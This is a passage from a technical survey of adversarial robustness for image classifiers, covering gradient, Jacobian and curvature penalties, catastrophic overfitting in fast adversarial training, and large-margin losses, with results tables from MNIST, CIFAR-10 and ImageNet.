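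Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained each network normally, then added the penalty in a second phase. On MNIST, this gave slightly better clean accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start. They measured robustness as the average length of the change that DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's length. The cross-Lipschitz penalty in the table, which was proposed earlier, penalises the differences between the logits' gradients for every pair of classes.

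| Training | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: change needed | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 20.7% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 1.2% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.3% | 23.4% | 88.6% | 1.4% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.6% | 29.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 34.2% | 89.2% | 3.4% |
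| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.5% | 6.0% |

The Jacobian penalty almost tripled the size of the change DeepFool needed to fool the network on CIFAR-10, without reducing clean accuracy. It also did best against FGSM. The loss-gradient penalty did better against JSMA on MNIST, which Jakubovitz and Giryes attributed to JSMA making large changes to a few pixels. Adversarial training hardly helped in this comparison, but neither the training nor any of the three attacks used PGD. DeepFool may also have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

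### One random direction in place of every class

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, made the Jacobian penalty much cheaper. Their method draws a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, uses it to combine the logits into a single number, and backpropagates that number to the image. With C for the number of classes,

‖J‖_F² = C × the average of ‖vᵀJ‖² over all directions v.

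The formula holds because the squared entries of v average 1/C each, while products of different entries average zero. Suppose a network has two logits with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), so ‖J‖_F² = 5. One random direction gives an estimate between 2 and 8, and the average over all directions is 5.

A single estimate can be far off, but training averages over a batch of images, so many of the errors cancel. With batches of 100 MNIST images, one random direction per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. The number of backward passes no longer depends on the number of classes, which matters for ImageNet, where the exact penalty needs 1,000 passes.

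*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used such a projection, and reported no loss of accuracy compared with the full calculation. Hoffman and colleagues then analysed the error and tested the method under attack. The technique is still in use. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes it alongside a variant that draws the random vector in the input space and measures how much the logits change as the input moves along it.

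On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights, reduced the norm to 4.6. Under PGD with a budget of up to 32/255, the network with the Jacobian penalty did better than an adversarially trained network. However, the adversarial training used only FGSM examples with changes of up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The attack's maximum budget was more than twelve times larger, so the result is weak evidence of how the penalty compares with adversarial training at a matching budget.

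### The ℓ1 version

For ℓ∞ attacks, the matching penalty is the sum of absolute derivatives. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, applied this to the whole Jacobian:

L(x, y) + λ Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|.

Seck and colleagues tested three MNIST networks against white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3. Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 increased robust accuracy from 22.6% to 45.1% in the first network, from 3.2% to 6.4% in the second and from 13.7% to 29.9% in the third, without lowering clean accuracy. The results varied widely between repeated runs. They concluded that the gain was significant but "clearly not enough to call it a robust model".

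Seck and colleagues then added a gradient penalty to adversarial training with FGSM. For the third network, robust accuracy rose from 95.5% with no penalty to 97.3% at λ = 50. It is hard to attribute this gain to the penalty, for two reasons. They trained some of these networks for longer. To save time, they had also replaced the full sum in the penalty with the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. That gradient can be made zero without changing the classifier's predictions, because subtracting the average logit from every logit makes their sum zero at every input but keeps their order.

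Researchers disagreed about where to measure the derivatives. Seck and colleagues argued that a penalty at the training images alone was ineffective and reported better results from applying it at FGSM examples too. Jakubovitz and Giryes got their best results with the penalty at the original images. The two groups used different norms and tests, so their findings do not settle the question.

### Finite differences

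By 2019, gradient penalties had not matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks, and double backpropagation was too slow for large networks. Finlay and Oberman addressed the speed by estimating the gradient's size from two values of the loss. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the input gradient and divide it by its length to get a direction d. Treat d as a constant from then on.
2. Move the image a small distance h along d and compute the loss there.
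3. Use the squared rate of change, ((L(x + hd, y) − L(x, y))/h)², as the penalty.

This penalty contains values of the loss but no derivatives, so differentiating it with respect to the weights takes only ordinary backpropagation. In the one-weight example with h = 0.01, the same step they used, the loss rises from 0.1269 to 0.1281. This gives an estimated slope of 0.1197, compared with a true slope of 0.1192.

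The small error comes from the curvature of the loss. Finlay and Oberman saw this as an advantage, because the penalty then also discourages upward curvature within the step. They found their method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. For ℓ∞ attacks, they penalised the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient, using the signs of the gradient's entries to set the direction d.

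### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In tests that predate AutoAttack, Finlay and Oberman evaluated their networks on 1,000 random images from each dataset. To expose any gradient masking, they ran four different attacks on every image: PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the Boundary attack (which uses no gradients) and the LogBarrier attack (which searches along the decision boundary). For each image, they kept the smallest change that fooled the network. PGD found it for most images, but the other attacks did so for a significant share.

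The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training used seven attack steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
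| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The gradient penalty made the network far more robust in less than half the time of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman described adversarial training as slightly better, by about 5 percentage points. That figure matches the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which beat the stronger penalty at both attack budgets and had higher clean accuracy. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points ahead of the penalty at that budget, but its clean accuracy was 7.3 points lower. The penalty came closest to adversarial training at the small budget, as one would expect from its first-order derivation.

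For ℓ2 attacks, the network trained with the penalty at λ = 1 had the largest average distance to an adversarial example, at 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 for ordinary training. This comparison favoured the penalty because it was in its ℓ2 form, whereas the adversarial training was aimed at ℓ∞ attacks.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a 50-layer network with the ℓ2 penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty. Earlier multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet had taken more than a week on dozens or hundreds of processors, although faster versions were appearing. The results below count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

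| ImageNet training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255 | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 0.55 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% | 1.14 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% | 1.75 |

The penalty tripled the average ℓ2 distance and gave useful protection at 2/255, but almost none at 8/255. The experiment showed that a gradient penalty could be used at ImageNet scale. Finlay and Oberman did not compare its robustness there with that of multi-step adversarial training, because training an ImageNet network that way would have taken too long.

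### Choosing the penalty weight

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. When λ is extremely large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives the same output for every image. Its gradient is zero and no attack can change its output, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw early signs of this in their most heavily penalised networks, whose accuracy was the same with and without an attack. Networks trained with larger values of λ also took longer to reach high accuracy on clean images.

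Between these extremes, a larger λ improves robustness, but each further gain comes with a greater loss of clean accuracy. In Finlay and Oberman's ℓ∞ experiment on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy at 2/255 by 45.9 points. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by another 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.5 points at 2/255, although it gained 11.7 points at 8/255. The trade-off worsened sooner with the ℓ2 penalty. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 79.7% and increased the average distance to an adversarial example only from 0.63 to 0.81.

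The right weight also depends on the form of the penalty. Hoffman and colleagues used 0.01 on MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes used 0.1, and Seck and colleagues used up to 50 with the penalty alone. These weights are not comparable, because a squared norm, an unsquared norm and a sum of absolute values differ greatly in size for the same network. Rescaling the pixel values also changes the derivatives. The first-order argument ties the weight to the attacker's budget only when the penalty is the unsquared dual norm of the loss gradient, so researchers tried several values and compared clean and robust accuracy.

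## Does it help to penalise curvature as well as slope?

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training images. If the slope changes quickly, the loss can still rise steeply a short distance from them. From 2018, researchers therefore penalised curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. These penalties made networks much more robust than ordinary training did. They also prevented a sudden failure that affects one-step adversarial training, although later methods avoid it without penalising curvature.

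### Zero slope, with an error nearby

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes the curvature of the loss:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 3,072 by 3,072. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest, ν, is the greatest upward curvature in any direction.

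If a two-class classifier with one input value has a loss of 0.1, a slope of zero and a curvature of 2,000 at some input, its loss at a distance r from that input is 0.1 + 1,000r². The classifier makes an error once the loss passes log 2 (0.693), at r = 0.024, or about 6/255. The first-order formula predicts no rise in loss at any distance, and a gradient penalty at this input would be zero. With a curvature of 20, the decision boundary would be ten times as far away, at 0.24.

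Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extended this argument to inputs where the slope is not zero. Let c be the rise in loss needed to cause an error. If the second-order expansion is accurate, the shortest ℓ2 change that fools a two-class classifier has a length of at least

(‖∇ₓL‖ / ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖∇ₓL‖²) − 1).

With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, this bound is close to 1 when the curvature is close to zero, and falls to 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and 0.25 at a curvature of 24. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

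This comparison holds the slope and c fixed, but training can change both. The loss of the earlier example classifier, with a logit of 2 and a slope of 1, has a curvature of 0.105. Multiplying the logits by 5 lowers this to 0.001 and leaves the margin at 2. Low curvature in the loss can therefore come from overconfidence, just as a small gradient can.

### Adversarial training lowers curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured how adversarial training changes the loss. They took 18-layer residual networks already trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and trained them further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. They then estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 random test images.

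Exact second derivatives would miss the jumps in slope between a ReLU network's linear pieces, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite distance apart:

Hz ≈ (∇ₓL(x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)) / h,

where z is a direction and h is the length of the step. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were very large and most were small. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller, and the decision boundaries looked flatter.

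Lower curvature also changed how attacks performed. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the ordinary network, PGD was far more effective than FGSM because the gradient changed from step to step. On the fine-tuned network, taking 20 steps instead of one lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

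### CURE

Lower curvature might have been a side effect of adversarial training and not the cause of the robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), minimises

L(x, y) + γ‖∇ₓL(x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)‖²,

where γ is the penalty weight. In the one-value example, a step of 0.01 takes the gradient from 0 to 20. The CURE penalty is then 400 before multiplying by γ, while an ordinary gradient penalty is zero.

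Averaging the penalty over random directions would measure the curvature in all of them, but it would need many gradient computations. CURE uses one direction per image, the sign of each gradient entry, scaled to length 1:

z = sign(∇ₓL) / ‖sign(∇ₓL)‖₂.

CURE penalised curvature along one direction, given by the signs of the gradient's components, for two reasons. First, only a few directions had high curvature, and the gradient tended to point towards the one with the most. The average cosine between the two was 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Second, the signs match the form of an ℓ∞ attack. Although CURE penalised only this direction, an estimate of the Hessian's overall size also fell during training.

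Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to normally trained networks for 20 passes through the training set. Each update needed two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack. The tests used twenty-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD at 12/255 on SVHN. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wider network | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
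|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9%, 0.0% | 94.6%, 0.0% | 96.3%, 0.9% |
| CURE | 81.2%, 36.3% | 83.1%, 41.4% | 91.1%, 28.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4%, 43.7% | 87.3%, 45.8% | 93%, 33% |

The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers, so the comparison is approximate. CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, which supports the view that low curvature partly causes that robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might come from higher-order effects or from a poor choice of γ and h.

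They also checked for gradient masking. On the wider network, PGD with 100 steps lowered robust accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from loss values, left it at 44.5%. If misleading gradients had been protecting the network, SPSA would probably have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

It is less clear how much CURE gains over a penalty on slope alone. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty reached similar robust accuracy at the same budget, with higher clean accuracy. However, they used a different network, and their penalty also discouraged some curvature.

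### Are networks too linear, or not linear enough?

These results seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called this explanation "currently generally accepted". Two years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that making the loss more linear near an image made the network more robust.

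Treating slope and curvature separately resolves part of the conflict. A linear classifier has no curvature, but it can still be vulnerable or robust, because its margin depends on the size of its slope relative to its score. For a given slope, upward curvature only helps the attacker.

The conflict is real for ordinary deep networks. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, no ℓ∞ attack could do better than FGSM. But in the experiment above, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.2% at a budget where FGSM left it at 38.0%. A trained network's adversarial examples therefore depend on how its slope changes as well as on how large the slope is.

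### Penalising the worst departure from a straight line

CURE measures the change in gradient at one chosen point. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched the whole budget for the point where the linear approximation is worst. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) − δ · ∇ₓL(x, y)|.

In the previous example, the loss is flat for a distance of 0.01 and then climbs with a slope of 100, so the gradient and the Hessian at the image are both zero. At a budget of 0.02, the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.1 but the true loss is 1.1, so γ is 1.

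By the definition of γ, no permitted change can alter the loss by more than |δ · ∇ₓL| + γ(ε, x). Qin and colleagues' method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both terms:

L(x, y) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ* · ∇ₓL(x, y)|,

where δ* is the change at which the linear approximation is worst, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ* takes an inner search, as in adversarial training:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
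2. Take gradient steps that increase the gap between the true loss and its linear approximation, staying within the budget.
3. Use the final change in both penalty terms and update the weights.

LLR's search needs few steps. With two steps and only the γ term, LLR reached 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack. Adversarial training with one or two steps scored 0% under the same attack, and its loss surface was jagged, with γ around 10. When adversarial training used four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%.

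The table gives results for a 40-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The strongest attack targeted each wrong class in turn. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 49.8% |
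| CURE | 84.5% | 45.5% |

LLR's lead over TRADES was small, and a TRADES network that its developers had published scored 52.6% under the same attack.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR gave 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR used two search steps instead of 30 and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of processors. The robust figures come from 1,000 images and a weaker attack, because targeting all 1,000 classes would have taken too long. At 16/255, LLR lowered clean accuracy to 51.2%, and no method kept robust accuracy above 8%.

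LLR also allowed a direct test of whether slope and curvature need separate penalties. For the cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues proved that

|δ · ∇ₓL| ≤ √(2(γ + e) / p_y),

where p_y is the probability of the true class and e is the error of a second-order approximation. With p_y = 0.9 and e close to zero, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit on the effect of the slope from 0.47 to 0.15. In their experiments, the γ term was enough by itself, but adding the slope term worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

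The effects of the two penalties overlap, since penalising slope can also lower curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured departures from linearity on 10,000 ImageNet images. Penalising the gradient norm reduced them by about two orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training, and adversarial training reduced them further.

### Catastrophic overfitting

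The 0% scores for one-step adversarial training are due to catastrophic overfitting, in which FGSM training works for many epochs and then the model loses almost all its robustness to PGD within a single epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure and recommended starting FGSM from a random point to avoid it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network through the collapse, which came around epoch 23 at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. One FGSM step no longer led towards high loss, so the network was training on examples that were barely adversarial.

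Random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the benefit to smaller changes. When a random start plus a step is clipped to fit the budget, the resulting change is shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. When training stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with random starts.

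Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters, the small patterns of weights that the layer slides across an image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

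### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to FGSM training:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)),

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty depends on the directions of the two gradients but not on their lengths. If the gradient changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), GradAlign's penalty is zero, while a squared difference like CURE's is 25. If it changes from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), GradAlign's penalty is 1. GradAlign leaves the size of the slope to adversarial training and keeps the FGSM direction useful.

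With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget tested, including 32/255, or when training lasted 200 epochs. It matched the clean accuracy of adversarial training with ten-step PGD and came closer to its robust accuracy than the other fast methods did. The penalty needs double backpropagation, so training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. On ImageNet, FGSM training alone did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary there.

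### Cheaper penalties

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the need to differentiate gradients. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random point between them, c = (1 − α)a + αb. It then penalises

|L(c) − (1 − α)L(a) − αL(b)|².

If the loss is linear, the value at c is the weighted average of the values at a and b, and the penalty is zero. In the one-value example with a curvature of 2,000, the loss is 1.0 at the points 0.03 either side of the input and 0.1 at their midpoint, so the gap is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.81. ELLE needs only three extra forward passes, although these use more memory.

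On CIFAR-10, FGSM training took 5.1 minutes, ELLE 6.3 and GradAlign 15.9. The variant ELLE-A applies the penalty only after the gap becomes unusually large. At 8/255, ELLE-A reached 44.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. GradAlign reached 44.7%, adversarial training with ten-step PGD 47.0%, and versions of CURE and LLR 43.6% and 42.2%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also showed that some methods only delay the collapse until the budget is larger or training is longer. One is N-FGSM, which adds large random noise before the FGSM step. In a wide network trained for 200 epochs at 26/255, N-FGSM ended with 0% accuracy under PGD and ELLE with 14.3%. At 8/255, where N-FGSM did not collapse, it scored 41.9% and ELLE 39.4%, so the penalty lowered robustness when there was no collapse to prevent.

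ELLE did less well in a later comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which trained each of more than twenty methods three times with the same network, schedule and data. ELLE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. Its average under fifty-step PGD was 47.2%, so testing with PGD alone would have missed much of the problem.

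GradAlign was more stable and reached 48.0%, but took 5,612 seconds to train. PGD adversarial training with a running average of the weights reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images in 200 classes, GradAlign took longer than PGD training and was less robust. GradAlign was originally meant to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, so these results weaken the case for using it on larger images.

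### Using curvature to choose the attack

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) used curvature to set the size of the training attack instead of penalising it. They found that a collapsed network could resist FGSM attacks of size 6/255 yet fail against smaller ones of 2/255. The network had adapted to the fixed step size used in training, but the loss rose and fell at shorter distances.

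SORA compares the slope along the attack direction before and after the step. If the ratio of the second slope to the first is v, it sets the next step size to

α* = α₀ / (1 − v),

up to a maximum of twice the budget, with α₀ = 0.02. The formula comes from finding the peak of a second-order approximation. If the slope halves over a step of 0.02, it should reach zero at 0.04, which is the step size the formula gives. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate costs almost nothing. SORA applies it to later batches and gives each input value a random step between zero and α*.

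On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the maximum step, but on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it adjusted the step throughout training. SORA's robust accuracy on PathMNIST was 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues found no settings for the earlier fast methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. They also found the cosine between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged, so it can serve as an early warning.

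### Is curvature the cause of the collapse?

GradAlign and ELLE show that keeping the loss close to linear can prevent catastrophic overfitting. In experiments on a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reported that this may be sufficient but is not necessary. Two later papers describe what the network has learned when it fails, not the shape of its loss, so their accounts could be compatible with high curvature. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger.

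Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead. Over 100 batches of FGSM training, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so it gave ordinary training little signal to move the weights back.

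Pan's remedy for collapse resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. The underlying training method penalises the difference between the logits for clean and attacked images. This penalty measures slope over a finite distance, so it can detect a rise that the gradient at the image misses, without a separate curvature term. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Those four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost equal to PGD training with averaged weights, and took about half the time. They are weak evidence of reliability, because Pan calculated that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset failed with plain FGSM training because the averaged weights lost their robustness too.

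## Can a loss function enlarge the margin directly?

Penalties on slope and curvature enlarge margins only indirectly, and some can be reduced just by rescaling the logits, which does not move the decision boundary. Several groups therefore included the distance to the boundary in the training loss. For deep networks, these methods have to estimate the distance, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

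### The support vector machine

The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier from the 1990s that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, a correctly classified point x lies at a distance y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, and the SVM maximises the smallest of these distances.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the boundary nor the distances to it. The SVM fixes the scale by requiring y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point, with equality for the nearest ones. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖₂, so the shortest w that meets the requirement gives the largest margin. In the earlier linear example, w = (3, 4) gave the point (2, 1) a score of 10. If this is the nearest training point, w must be divided by 10 to give it a score of 1. The new w is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the margin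 is 1/0.5 = 2, as before.

A deep network has no single weight vector w, so fixing the scale of the logits no longer makes the margin a simple function of the weights. Training can still require a logit margin of at least 1, as the SVM does, but this does not control the margin in input space.

### The linearised margin

The usual substitute applies the linear formula at each image separately. A change δ reaches the boundary with a rival class j when the two logits tie. Replacing both logits by their first-order approximations turns this condition into

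f_y(x) − f_j(x) + (∇ₓf_y(x) − ∇ₓf_j(x)) · δ = 0.

A change of size ‖δ‖ can close the gap by at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of the difference in gradients. The smallest change that closes it completely therefore has size

m_j(x) = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇ₓf_y(x) − ∇ₓf_j(x)‖*.

The linearised margin is the smallest m_j over all rival classes. It is negative if the network misclassifies the image. DeepFool uses the same formula at each step.

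Rescaling the logits changes the loss gradient but not m_j. Adding the same function of the input to every logit also leaves m_j unchanged, although it can make the Jacobian much larger. A plain gradient penalty falls only when the network gets flatter, while m_j also grows when the gap between the logits grows proportionally faster than its slope.

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues built a loss on this formula in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018). They credit Huang and colleagues with deriving it earlier for adversarial training. In 2017, Matyasko and Chau also used a similar linearisation as a defence, with results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that Elsayed and colleagues call promising.

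### The large-margin loss

The loss of Elsayed and colleagues sets a target distance γ and charges each image for falling short of it:

max over j ≠ y of max(0, γ − m_j(x)).

Suppose an image has two rival classes, with m_j equal to 2 and 1, and γ is 2.5. The shortfalls are 0.5 and 1.5, and the loss is the larger of them, 1.5. An alternative version adds them to get 2. If the image were misclassified and 0.4 beyond the boundary, its shortfall would be 2.9, the distance back to the boundary plus the full target of 2.5.

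The loss can also apply to hidden layers. The method then takes gradients with respect to h_ℓ, the outputs of layer ℓ, instead of x, and sums the losses over the chosen layers. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The result at a hidden layer estimates how far that layer's outputs would have to move to cause an error. Earlier layers can stretch or shrink distances, so a large distance at a hidden layer does not guarantee a large margin at the input.

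Elsayed and colleagues added a cross-entropy term, which sped up training. They also treated the denominator of m_j as a constant when differentiating the loss with respect to the weights, and recomputed it for each batch. This reduced computation by avoiding second derivatives, and on MNIST it made little difference to accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

The shortcut partly brings back the scaling problem. For the earlier classifier with one weight w and the input x = 2, the logit is 2w and the linearised margin is 2w/|w|. This margin is 2 for every positive w, so its true derivative with respect to w is zero. Holding the denominator at its value for w = 1 makes the derivative 2, so training increases w although the boundary does not move.

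The choice of γ also makes the method less like an SVM. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues tried a target γ of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, using the same value at every layer. In one run they plotted, the estimated distance at the input averaged only about 100 on test images, compared with about 70 for cross-entropy. Almost no image can have reached its target at the input, so the loss kept penalising even images that were already relatively far from the boundary.

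### What the loss achieved

Elsayed and colleagues tested the loss with noisy labels, small training sets and attacks. On unaltered images with full training data, it matched cross-entropy's accuracy, at 99.4% on MNIST and 78% on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results where the two losses differed. In the transfer test, the attacker made the adversarial examples against an ordinary network.

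| Test | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% of training labels wrong | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, transfer attack at ε = 0.1 | 67% | 90% |
| ImageNet, white-box FGSM at ε = 0.1 | 33% | 44% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss raised accuracy under a transfer attack at ε = 0.1 by about 14 percentage points. With only 68 training images on MNIST, it raised clean accuracy by about 3.7 points. Networks with margins at all layers did better than those with a margin only at the input. The ℓ∞ version was the most robust on MNIST, where the attacks were also in ℓ∞.

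The attacks were FGSM and an iterated version of it. Several of the largest gains came from transferred examples, which are easier to resist than white-box ones. The gains did not carry over to stronger tests. In a 2025 ablation, training with the loss gave 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Deep Defense

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, replaced the one-step estimate with a full run of DeepFool. Their method fine-tunes a trained network in three steps:

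1. Run DeepFool on each training image to find a change Δ that makes the network err.
2. Add exp(−c‖Δ‖/‖x‖) to the loss if the network classifies the image correctly, and exp(d‖Δ‖/‖x‖) if it does not, with c and d as positive constants. For a misclassified image, DeepFool aims at the true class, so the penalty pulls the boundary towards the image.
3. Differentiate through all of DeepFool's steps to find how each weight affects the length of Δ.

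The exponential gives vulnerable images more weight. With c = 25, a correctly classified image adds 0.61 to the penalty if a change of 2% of its length is enough to get it misclassified, and 0.08 if the change must be 10%. Yan and colleagues found that with a linear function, a few very robust images dominated the penalty and the vulnerable ones received too little weight.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two networks. PGD had a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), and the distances are the average ℓ2 lengths of DeepFool's perturbations.

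| Training | Small network: clean, PGD | DeepFool distance | Larger network: clean, PGD | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7%, 21.3% | 0.18 | 89.6%, 34.4% | 0.30 |
| Fixed set of DeepFool examples | 80.7%, 27.1% | 0.21 | 89.9%, 45.5% | 0.37 |
| Deep Defense | 81.7%, 45.1% | 0.36 | 90.0%, 51.1% | 0.40 |

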